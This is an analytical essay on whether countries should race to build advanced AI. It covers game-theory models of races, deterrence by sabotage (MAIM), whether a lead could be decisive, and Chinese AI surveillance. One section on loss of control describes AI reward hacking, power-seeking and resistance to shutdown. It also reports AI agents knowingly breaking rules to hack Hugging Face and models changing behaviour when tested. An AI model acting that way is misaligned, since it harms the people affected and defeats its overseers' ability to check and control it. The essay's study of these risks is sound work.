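| Race alone; both hold back; hold back alone; both race | Chicken | Do the opposite of the rival |
| Both hold back; race alone; hold back alone; both race | No dilemma | Hold back |

In the last two games, "if we stop, they will not" is a reason to stop, because a government that believed a two-sided race would probably kill everyone would gain nothing by joining one. But some people have considered defeat worse than death. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials who think this way could accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind a rival.

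The two countries may disagree about which game they are playing. If Washington sees a stag hunt and Beijing sees a prisoner's dilemma, Beijing will race, and Washington's best reply is to race too. A country that wants restraint therefore has to consider how dangerous its rival believes the technology is, as well as how dangerous it actually is. To make an agreement work, countries in a stag hunt mainly need proof that the others are complying, while countries in a prisoner's dilemma also need penalties for cheating.

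### Choosing how careful to be

Both tables treat racing as a yes-or-no choice, but real developers also choose how many precautions to take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race, which is about that second choice. It was a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and a journal version followed in 2016.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The other teams' precautions do not affect this risk.

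A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, the teams do not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, *μ*, determines how much skill counts compared with recklessness. If *μ* is small, all the teams have similar skill, and one that skimps on safety can easily overtake a more skilled one.

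Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. The calculation is simplest when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, because the first AI works with probability *s* and the team prefers its own success to a rival's by *e*. Against this gain, disaster becomes more likely by *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases that the team would have won anyway. In equilibrium the gain and the cost balance:

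*ε* × *s* × *e* / *μ* = *ε* / *n*, so *s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*).

If this comes to more than 1, the teams take full precautions. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. The paper has similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* set at 1, the three formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
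|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the danger throughout the model, because teams that can accept a rival's success have less reason to take risks to prevent it. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

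More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by being reckless. The exception is when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. With *μ* at 6 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from about 2% to about 0.5%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

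Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that a race is safest when nobody knows how capable any team is. When everyone knows, the leader can see how close the runner-up is and sets its safety level at its lead divided by *e*, the enmity between teams. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own precautions far enough to overtake. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of only 0.1 and so a 90% chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.5 lowers the chance to 50%.

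This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead makes room for caution. It also limits the critics' case against latecomers, because in this version only the two strongest teams affect the danger. A country that joins the race adds to the danger if it gets close to the leader, but not if it stays a distant third.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team cannot withdraw, but a small extension shows when withdrawing would be better than racing. Suppose there are two teams, neither knows anyone's capability, and enmity (*e*) is 0.5. If one leaves, the other has no reason to skimp on safety, so the team that left gets 1 − *e*, or 0.5, for certain. If it stays, it wins half the time and gets 0.75 × *s* on average. Here *s* equals *μ* as long as *μ* is below 1, so leaving is better whenever *μ* is below two-thirds. A team should therefore withdraw when recklessness would decide the race and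 it could tolerate the other side's success. At full enmity, leaving is worth 0 and is never better than staying.

The extension often makes withdrawal look better than it would be. A company with no rivals may still be careless because it is impatient or does not believe in the danger. If one of three teams withdrew, the other two would keep competing.

The model is also very simple, as its authors acknowledge. Its teams know either everything or nothing about each other's strength, whereas real teams have a rough idea. The race is over in a single move, so nobody can learn, wait or react. Safety always slows a team down, although in practice customers and armies may prefer a system that reliably does what they ask. Every team dislikes every other team equally, but Britain would mind an American success much less than a Chinese one. The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured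 *μ* or *e* for real laboratories.

### When states can wait

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), extends the race model to multiple periods. Two states gradually learn about a risky technology, and which one learns faster depends on luck. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Waiting is risky because the rival may win in the meantime, but a state that reaches the highest of three levels of knowledge can deploy the technology safely.

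A state's payoff is 0 if it wins and −*e* if it loses, and both states get −1 if there is a disaster. Because *e* is less than 1, each would rather lose than suffer a disaster. Either state can cause the disaster, unlike in the Armstrong model, where only the winner can. A state may therefore rush to win partly because it fears what a reckless rival would do if the race continued.

The main result in *Safety Not Guaranteed* is that the danger can rise or fall when the state that is behind catches up. If enmity is moderate, or if the laggard is too weak to have much chance of winning, it deploys a risky technology only if it catches up, so widening the gap makes everyone safer. But if enmity is high and the laggard is strong enough to win by taking the risk, it deploys the technology even while behind. Catching up then reduces the danger, because the laggard can compete with a technology it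 understands better. In the Armstrong model, when everyone's capability is known, a bigger lead never makes the race more dangerous.

On this account, it matters a great deal whether China, which is six or seven months behind, is a weak or a capable laggard. American chip controls might set it back too far to compete for some military uses of AI, or they might leave it just strong and hostile enough to deploy systems it had not properly tested. The model does not show which is more likely.

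Safety research that makes the technology modestly safer can also raise the total risk of disaster, because states may start using a version they had considered too dangerous. In one of the paper's numerical examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, neither state deploys anything until the laggard catches up or one of them masters the technology. Below about 17%, both use the most powerful version from the start. Larger improvements in safety reduce the total risk. Stafford and colleagues base these results on the least dangerous equilibrium, so the risk among real states could be higher.

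Their paper also discusses countries outside the main contest. If the United States were developing a new weapon, they write, Britain would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to catch up, but Russia might. They consider whether middle powers should help a laggard catch up or help a leader extend its lead. Either could reduce the danger in the right circumstances, but they warn against treating this as general advice and suspect that reducing enmity would often work better. A middle power can affect the race in these ways without building a frontier model.

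Later work has qualified the claim that ignorance is safest. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, point out that a state which overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety, while one that learns it is far behind may give up. In their model, states that know each other's strength usually run less risk than states that know only their own, except when a small lead nearly guarantees victory. Exaggerating China's progress may therefore harm even people who want the United States to win.

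The same incentives affect companies. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn have modelled firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. According to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), they find that firms may keep racing even when they expect AGI to do more harm than good, because a firm that dropped out would lose its chance of winning and still suffer in a catastrophe. They also find that if one firm can convincingly commit to going slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off.

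So the claim that rivals won't stop if one country does can be false even when all of them are selfish, provided that the country has enough effect on the race for the others to respond and can make its promise to stop believable. A country with little effect on the race could keep its promise without changing what its rivals do.

A country that is behind might also be able to get something in return for holding back. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the country that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions, both sides gain by keeping to the pact, so nobody has to enforce it. The country that holds back then doesn't end up worse off, but a country with no realistic chance of building the technology has little to bargain with.

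### How much extra risk is worth taking?

The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers. Let *r* be the chance of an AI catastrophe, which is worth 0. If there is no catastrophe, let *q* be the chance that a democracy leads, *U* the value of the future if it does, and *W* the value if a rival leads instead. As before, a small 1 means taking part and a small 0 means abstaining. Taking part pays if

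(1 − *r₁*) × [*q₁U* + (1 − *q₁*)*W*] > (1 − *r₀*) × [*q₀U* + (1 − *q₀*)*W*].

Each side is the chance of avoiding catastrophe multiplied by the average value of the future that follows. Suppose *U* is 1 and *W* is 0.5, so a future led by a rival is half as good, and the risk of catastrophe if the country abstains is 10%.

The first case is a leading power whose participation raises the chance of a democratic lead from 0.2 to 0.7. If it abstains, the future is worth 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.54. If it participates, the future is worth (1 − *r₁*) × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.85 × (1 − *r₁*). Abstaining and participating are worth the same when *r₁* is about 36%.

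A middle power whose democratic ally is already in the race raises the chance of a democratic lead only from 0.70 to 0.71 by taking part. The same calculation gives 0.765 for abstaining and 0.855 × (1 − *r₁*) for taking part, so the limit on *r₁* is about 10.5%. The table also covers cases where the rival's leadership is nearly as good as a democracy's and where it is as bad as a catastrophe.

| Value of a rival's lead (*W*) | Highest risk a leading power should accept | Highest risk a middle power should accept |
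|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 15% | about 10.1% |
| 0.5 | about 36% | about 10.5% |
| 0 | about 74% | about 11.3% |

The leading power's 36% shows how strong the race argument can be for a country that could decide who leads. The argument is also alarming, because a government could accept more than three times the original risk of catastrophe and still be acting rationally by its own estimates. The officials whom Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry about could accept a double-digit risk without being foolish or fanatical. A rival with these values reversed could make the same calculation and add its own risk.

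For the middle power, a one-point gain in the chance of a democratic lead justifies only about half a point of extra risk. Even if a rival's lead were as bad as a catastrophe, the middle power should accept only 1.3 points of extra risk. Warnings about how bad a world under autocratic AI would be are therefore a much stronger argument for American participation than for British.

A middle power may still have good reason to take part. If its participation adds no risk, a gain of one point is still a gain. If its participation makes AI safer, it should take part even if that has no effect on who leads, but it has to explain how its work would lower the risk. In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a government-backed project that puts safety ahead of speed can lead private competitors to be more careful. That argument wouldn't justify a national champion that tried to catch up with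 the leaders as quickly as possible.

Raising *W* from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the leading power's limit from 36% to about 15%. This change reflects only a different judgement of how bad it would be for the rival to lead; the technology and the rival's determination stay the same. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about chips, models and the danger of losing control, and still disagree about whether the United States should accept a 25% risk.

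These limits also depend on the rival behaving the same way whether or not the country takes part. If the leading power's restraint instead led the rival to slow down, the risk if it abstained might be 5% rather than 10%, and the chance of a democratic lead might be 0.5 rather than 0.2, since neither side would be pulling away. With *W* back at 0.5, abstaining would be worth 0.95 × 0.75, or about 0.71, and the most risk the leading power should accept by taking part would fall from 36% to about 16%.

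## What would winning the race mean, and could a lead be kept?

The race argument holds only if leading in frontier AI gives a country power over others. How much power it gives, and for how long, depends on the kind of contest. People who talk about an AI race may mean a sprint to a finish line, a contest that never ends, or the spread of a useful technology with no winner.

Prasad and Welch think the AI race is an endless contest rather than one with a finish line. They make this argument in *AI Race*, a ChinaTalk article answering the 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to stop training more powerful models for six months. In what they call a definite race, the result is permanent and it doesn't matter who was ahead on the way. The first country to colonise the Moon, for example, would be very hard to dislodge. In an indefinite race, a country has to stay ahead the whole time, but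 it can also recover from a defeat. Their example is the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War. HMS Dreadnought outclassed every other warship when Britain unveiled it in 1906, but Germany could build dreadnoughts too, and neither navy gained an irreversible edge.

*The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, takes the third view. It describes AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or telecommunications, that can raise growth wherever people use it. The leading American and Chinese companies compete for market share in a nearly zero-sum game, and the school suggests that people mistake this for a contest between nations.

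Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the word "race" only for contests with a finish line. They point out that every government wants a bigger economy, but there is no GDP race. The finish line in AI would be a decisive strategic advantage. If AI doesn't offer such an advantage, they add, losing is much less frightening, because the losers can resist the winner and may catch up.

| | Finish line | Endless contest | Technology that spreads |
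|---|---|---|---|
| What the leader gains | The power to dominate everyone else | An economic and military edge while it lasts | Earlier benefits, and control of some supplies |
| Can the others recover? | No | Yes, at a cost | Yes, by adopting the technology |
| What a country needs most | To arrive first | Never to fall far behind | To use AI well and avoid depending on one supplier |

The argument that a country should accept a serious risk of catastrophe to win the AI race depends on the race having a lasting winner. If a country that lost could later catch up, avoiding that loss would be a much weaker reason to take the risk.

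### The case for a finish line

In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, set out a plan for winning the race. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly, and keep chips and chip-making machines from its rivals. It would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported the coalition. As more countries joined, the remaining rivals would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the contest and accepting a share of the benefits. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left the democracies without a serious rival.

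Amodei calls the plan the "entente" strategy. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark reports that others privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China", and argues that it is against American security interests whatever one's ethics. Amodei has since become more cautious. He wrote in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, that it was "deeply unclear" whether human institutions were mature enough for such power, and in September 2026 he called on the industry to pace its development.

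Leopold Aschenbrenner made the fullest case for a finish line in June 2024. His own chapter abstracts for *Situational Awareness* and a reader's *Summary of Situational Awareness* give the main steps:

1. AI that matches human researchers takes over AI research, and about a year later vastly superhuman systems exist.
2. Those systems speed up every field of science and technology, including weapons.
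3. The country that has them gains a decisive military advantage over countries that don't.
4. China is still in the contest, and if it won, it might be able to make totalitarian rule permanent.
5. The United States should therefore build power stations and data centres on a wartime scale, and protect its laboratories from spies.
6. Making superhuman AI safe is difficult but probably possible, and a country with a comfortable lead can spend some of it on that work.

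Aschenbrenner also expected Washington to use its lead to set up an international safety regime. So both he and Amodei saw victory as a way to end the race on good terms. Neither plan works if the lead is too small to make rivals accept those terms, or disappears before they do.

### Could a lead of months be enough?

China is probably six or seven months behind the United States. Aschenbrenner argues that even so short a lead could let one country dominate the other, because AI research will soon advance much further in a month. Suppose that machines take over AI research and make it ten times as fast, and that an American laboratory reaches this point seven months before a Chinese one. By the time the Chinese laboratory gets there, the American one will have made as much progress as it would have in 70 months, or almost six years, at the old pace.

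Many researchers think acceleration on this scale is possible. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, in which more than half of the participants gave at least even odds that technology would advance over ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. They also suggest that coding agents, which now do much of AI engineering, may be an early stage of this acceleration. But the survey records opinions about something nobody has seen. Even a six-year lead in ordinary weapons would be very unlikely to let one large nuclear power disarm another.

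Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only under two conditions. First, military capability would have to improve suddenly, because rivals could match a gradual improvement with their own projects, or see defeat coming and interfere. Second, the improvement would have to overcome nuclear deterrence, because a country that could still destroy an American city in retaliation would not be at America's mercy, even if its AI were poor.

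Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a narrow lead would give a country a decisive advantage. They imagine AI systems numbered by capability. Racers tend to assume that at some level, say 30, a system would dominate everything below it, including level 29. But dominance might require a wide margin, such as level 30 against level 15. A country seven months ahead would then need to climb more than two levels a month to gain a decisive advantage.

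There are practical obstacles to opening up such a margin. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work on earlier general-purpose technologies by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who think AI is unlikely to turn quickly into military dominance. Armies need drones and other weapons to be manufactured in large numbers, and robotics has advanced more slowly than software. Extra data and computing power also bring diminishing returns, so pushing the frontier forward costs more than catching up with it. Supporters of racing can reply that AI systems might discover much more efficient training methods, and that each improvement would help to find the next. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this could produce a large lead, provided that the improvements don't become harder to find.

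Whether advanced AI could undermine nuclear deterrence is harder to settle. Some analysts worry that it could locate missile submarines and mobile launchers, or run an impenetrable missile defence. James Fearon, a political scientist, argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods and would be hard even for a superintelligence to overcome. Rendall and colleagues reply that humans may be no better at foreseeing how a superintelligence could do this than gorillas are at foreseeing how humans could defeat them.

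The reply is fair, because nobody can rule out a weapon that nobody has thought of. It gives a government reason to fear a rival's superintelligence, but very little reason to count on its own. A lead of months could therefore bring a decisive advantage, but only with both a very sharp acceleration and a way round nuclear deterrence, and people who make the race argument usually take both for granted.

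### If there is no finish line

Prasad and Welch's case for competing does not depend on a decisive advantage. Their main economic worry is that if China developed economically transformative AI first, the gap between the two economies could grow exponentially. They add that the bigger economy tends to win a long war. Germany and Japan had better forces in the early years of the Second World War, but the Allies could replace their losses and recover from their mistakes. American car factories helped build tanks and aircraft, and AI could move from civilian to military work even more easily.

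How fast the economic gap would grow depends on how long the follower goes without the technology. Suppose that transformative AI raises annual growth from 3% to 10%, and that one country gets it *T* years before another. By the time the second country gets it, the first has grown relative to the second by a factor of

(1.10 / 1.03)^*T*.

A country that follows seven months later ends up about 4% behind. After that both countries grow at 10% a year and the percentage gap stops widening. A ten-year delay would put the first country 93% ahead. An exponential gap would therefore require the follower to be shut out for years, which is unlikely unless export controls become much more effective, because China has recently followed within months.

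Both sides of this argument cite Ding's research. ChinaTalk uses it to show that great powers have to make good use of general-purpose technologies, while Katzke and Futerman use it to show that a state can remain competitive without being at the technological forefront. These points are compatible, and together they favour a country that spreads AI through its economy over one that concentrates on building the best model.

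The Bennett School takes this argument furthest. Electricity took decades to produce measurable gains in productivity, and the school considers the AI industry's talk of superintelligence next year "fanciful" and harmful. Supporters of the race can object that AI, unlike electricity, might do much of the work needed to adopt it. That would shorten the delay for followers as well as for the leader.

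A technology that spreads can still give some countries power over others. The Bennett School accuses the United States of using its control of key global infrastructure to punish countries that don't act in its interests, and says that China's past investments in infrastructure give it leverage over many African and Central Asian economies. A government can hold this power without having the best model, provided it controls something that others cannot easily replace. This danger is a reason to find alternative suppliers. The school also argues that arms-race talk harms middle powers by making national policy look like a choice between Washington and Beijing.

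### Could the leader keep what it built?

Winning the race is worthwhile only if rivals can't catch up soon afterwards. Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that American laboratories treated security as an afterthought and were handing the key secrets of AGI to the Chinese Communist Party "on a silver platter". The most valuable secret is a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them has the model.

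Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level scale of security, on which a company at the top level can fend off a determined attack by a powerful state. In 2025, when they wrote, most assessments put AI companies at level two or three, and no quick fix would have raised them to level four or five within a few months. Katzke and Futerman add that people are always a weak point, since spies can bribe, blackmail or persuade them, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Stricter security would also have drawbacks, since constant surveillance might deter the best researchers, and a project concentrated on one well-guarded site would be easier to destroy in a single attack.

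Supporters of racing can reply that stealing a model doesn't give a rival the chips to run it on. American laboratories have an estimated 16 times the computing power of their Chinese rivals, so they could run far more copies of the same model. That would be a considerable advantage if AI systems were doing the research. AI might also make computers much harder to break into. But a rival that stole one version could steal the next, and while this might not put it ahead, it could easily keep it close enough to stop the leader from dominating it.

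Distillation also shortens a lead. Companies can stop some of it by limiting access to their models, but they lose customers by doing so. During an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems quickly build better ones, a laboratory might keep its newest models to itself, leaving imitators nothing to copy.

Open release spreads models even faster, because any country with enough chips can run a published model. As long as Chinese companies keep publishing their best models, a country that builds none of its own need not be much further behind the frontier than China is. But a company that believed it had reached superintelligence would have strong reasons to stop publishing.

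Even a perfectly guarded lead would probably shrink in time. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. The winner would then have to stop everyone else from building it, by agreement or by force. Amodei's offer of shared benefits and Aschenbrenner's safety regime were both meant to do this. Winning the race, as both describe it, would therefore end in an international agreement on AI whose terms the winner would largely dictate.

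### Would rivals wait?

A government that expected a rival to gain a decisive advantage would have strong reasons to act before that happened. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a strategy on this in "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025). They called it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence. Each state would hold back from building superintelligence because it would expect its rivals to wreck the project, by covert sabotage if possible, open cyberattack if necessary, and bombing data centres as a last resort. They argued that threatening a rival's project was cheaper and less likely to fail than trying to outrun it.

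Katzke and Futerman reach a similar view of rivals' motives in *The Manhattan Trap*, which they present as an internal critique of the race argument. They accept without argument its assumptions that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states are well informed and put their own survival first. If both are true, an American project would threaten the survival of China and Russia. In 1990 Washington and Moscow agreed to reduce the incentive for a first nuclear strike by favouring weapons that could survive one. A superintelligence that could find and destroy those weapons would undo that protection. China might therefore risk a limited cyber or conventional attack on data centres or chip factories, hoping that the United States would not answer with a full nuclear strike. In one war game about such a race, the states that were behind regularly went to war with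 the leader.

They consider three ways in which the United States might escape this danger. Its rivals might not realise how important superintelligence was, but then they would not be racing and America would have no need to. America might hide its project, but its use of energy, chips and researchers would be hard to conceal. Or China might hold off from attacking because it thought it could win, but that would require a race so close that America had no lead to use for safety work. Spying makes the problem worse, because a rival that can steal the technology will keep up, and one that can't has more reason to attack.

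Rendall and colleagues are less certain that a rival would attack. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it arrives. Cyberattacks might fail, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with another nuclear power over work that looked harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if it could see an intelligence explosion under way in a rival's data centres. Taiwan makes this more likely because China claims the island, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

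Rendall and colleagues also describe how a race could lead to war by mistake. Governments can count missiles and aircraft, but tests of AI are imprecise and often misleading, so two governments may reach different conclusions about who is stronger. Each might enter a confrontation expecting to win, and one might not know that the other had already broken into its computers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that AI could help locate nuclear weapons and leave less time for decisions. A country that believed, even wrongly, that its weapons were vulnerable might keep them ready to fire at short notice.

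Prasad and Welch, by contrast, think an American lead keeps the peace by deterring China, and that losing it, even briefly, might tempt Xi Jinping to attack Taiwan. They borrow the phrase "temporal claustrophobia" from the historian Nick Mulder to describe the feeling among a declining power's leaders that they must act now or never. One of their examples is Japan, which attacked the United States in 1941 because it expected its dependence on America to grow.

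But the example also weakens their argument. Japan attacked a stronger country because it expected its own position to get worse. A Chinese government that watched America approach a permanent advantage would be in much the same situation. A steady American lead might deter China, but the plan for a decisive advantage requires a fast-growing lead, which might provoke China instead.

Sabotage isn't a dependable way to stop a race either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think MAIM could slow development but not halt it, because better algorithms and chips will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary. If defences against hacking and sabotage improved, missiles would be the only threat left, and a government might hit the wrong building. MAIM also depends on every important government believing in it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether it would be more dangerous than a race,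 but think it deserves consideration if a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage seemed close.

### Would the winner control what it had built?

A country gains nothing from reaching superintelligence first if the system then escapes its control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely that is, but they argue that the assumed decisive military advantage would increase the risk. A system able to overwhelm the world's armed forces could also overwhelm the country that made it. Gaining such an advantage would also probably require very rapid improvement, leaving engineers little time to check whether the methods that controlled one system still worked on a far more powerful successor. They also warn that even if the winner keeps control of the system, the few people in charge of it could overthrow democracy at home.

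Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the same point against Aschenbrenner's account of how a small lead becomes decisive. An intelligence explosion might open a wide gap between two countries, but it would also raise the chance that both would lose control. If people lose control, nobody has a decisive strategic advantage, or at least no government does.

Rendall and colleagues explain why control might fail. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, developers reward a system for the behaviour they want, but the system may find another way to get the reward, or behave well in training for reasons that lead it to act differently later. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily with more power and resources, and almost none after being switched off, so a capable system might resist control without any hostility towards people. By October 2026 they could cite real cases of AI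 agents knowingly breaking rules in pursuit of a reward, from the investigations of the July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face. They also note that frontier models can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes change their behaviour.

None of those systems was superintelligent, and people stopped the agents. The incidents show that the problem already exists at current levels of ability, but not whether it will get worse or whether researchers will solve it. Rendall and colleagues accept that a disaster is far from certain. They quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

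The racers' best reply is that faster AI development also helps safety research. It gives researchers more powerful systems to study, and AI systems could eventually do much of the research themselves. In 2023 OpenAI planned to build an automated safety researcher, and Google DeepMind has proposed using AI to help people supervise AI. If safety research can advance only as fast as the models do, slowing the models down helps less than critics expect.

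Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer with a distinction from Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk. A developer's safety range is the level of capability it can handle safely, and its capability frontier is the level it has reached. The developer has to stop whenever the frontier is about to pass the safety range. Much safety research consists of tests to detect this point, and the results are of little use to a developer that feels it cannot stop.

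Aschenbrenner would agree that developers may need to stop, and he wanted a lead for that reason. But a country seven months ahead can pause for at most seven months before its rival catches up, and for less if it wants to stay ahead. That isn't enough if making the next system safe takes two years. A two-year lead would give rivals more reason to attack or steal, and the country would also need the discipline to use the time.

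Solving the technical problem would not remove every danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how people could gradually lose control even if each AI system does what its user wants. Companies and governments that hand more decisions to AI would keep outcompeting those that don't, until people no longer control the institutions they depend on. A rapid series of disruptions could also wear down society's ability to respond. These risks could appear years after someone had "won", so a finish line is a poor description even of a world with superintelligence.

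### Would both sides rather hold back?

Katzke and Futerman describe war, loss of control and the concentration of power as successive barriers that a country would have to get past to win. If, for illustration, it had an 80% chance of getting past each one, its chance of getting past all three would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, even if nobody else got there first. They conclude that well-informed states would rather hold back together than race, which makes the contest a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt.

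They give each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will hold back is greater than one in nine. They infer that an agreement could work even if inspectors could not catch every violation.

The weakest part of *The Manhattan Trap* is the score it gives to being left behind. If superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage, being left behind is a disaster, and Katzke and Futerman say that a state would count being at an adversary's mercy among the worst outcomes. Yet their table scores it only one point below a two-sided race. If the score were −20 instead of 0, a state would need to be more than 72% sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. The assumption that makes the race so dangerous also makes trusting a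 rival more dangerous, so an agreement would need much better inspection than the paper suggests.

Katzke and Futerman are fairly optimistic about inspection. They adopt an account from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in which arms control often fails because inspectors who see enough to confirm that a state is complying also see enough to threaten its security. Inspection works best when a weapon looks different from civilian technology and isn't integrated into the rest of the economy. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, although AI in general would not. The project would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see, and no economy would depend on the superintelligence until it was built.

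A military project in a desert would fit that description, but the companies aiming for superintelligence also sell each model they build along the way, and the data centre that trains the next commercial model could train its more dangerous successor. Inspectors would need a way to identify models that were too powerful, as well as to locate the chips. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that inspection would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

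Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also prefer cooperation to racing, but they rely more on penalties for cheating. They suggest severe economic sanctions as a possible starting point, and admit that few people have worked out enforcement in detail. They also point out that states can cooperate on safety methods and preventing misuse before agreeing on any limit. Rendall and colleagues go further and recommend that the United States share its safety research even without an agreement, because it would not benefit if China lost control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevented unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

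One of Katzke and Futerman's own examples shows why timing matters. In this example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it stops, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which would end either in loss of control or in Chinese military dominance. A government that considers those outcomes equally bad will go ahead, because going ahead carries the lower risk. An agreement could change the calculation, but a government on the verge of success has little time to negotiate one, and its rival has little reason to believe the government will stop.

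## Does it matter whose values the leader holds?

The leader's values matter only if it can control its AI, so supporters of the race argument have to assume that it can. They say that a democracy would use AI to benefit its people, while an autocracy would use it to keep its people obedient. They have plenty of evidence of how China uses AI today, but it is harder to show how much would change if China took the lead, or what an American government or company would do with the same power.

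### Surveillance and censorship

China uses AI throughout its criminal justice system, as Ryan, Allen and colleagues found in *The party's AI* (2025). They wrote the report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, with funding from the Human Rights Foundation, using procurement documents, company filings and job advertisements. Police use AI for mass surveillance, and Beijing is pressing courts to let AI recommend judgments and sentences. The government is also developing language models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, with the stated purpose of monitoring what people write and say in those languages. The state is backing these models because companies had little reason to build good ones for such small markets.

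AI also carries out much of online censorship, deleting banned material within seconds. Chinese law makes companies censor their own platforms, and Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell smaller firms the tools to do it, which makes censorship cheaper.

Democracies have also done harm with AI. Ryan and colleagues mention racial profiling by predictive policing systems and automated welfare assessments that led to wrongful debt recovery. They argue that democracies usually cause such harm through neglect, while China causes it by design. Intent matters little to someone wrongly accused, but people in a democracy can go to court, talk to journalists and vote, which gives them a better chance of getting a bad system withdrawn.

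China also sells this technology abroad. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) compiled data on 1,636 international deals in surveillance AI, mainly facial recognition, from 2008 to 2021. China was the exporter in 250 of them and the United States in 215. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China, particularly in years of political unrest. American exports did not follow this pattern. Purchases in years of unrest coincided with a wider decline in the buyers' democratic institutions, although a government that was cracking down would probably have weakened those institutions anyway.

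Their averages also show that China's role is limited. A typical autocracy or weak democracy made 8.5 deals over the period, 2.2 with Chinese sellers and 0.8 with American ones. About three-quarters of its deals were with sellers outside China, so a government that wants to watch its opponents can buy elsewhere.

Eleven African governments have spent over $2 billion on facial recognition and car tracking with Chinese technology, according to Semafor's *Africa’s rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026). The research behind that figure, by Britain's Institute of Development Studies, found that Mozambique had put smart cameras where the political opposition was concentrated, IPS News reports.

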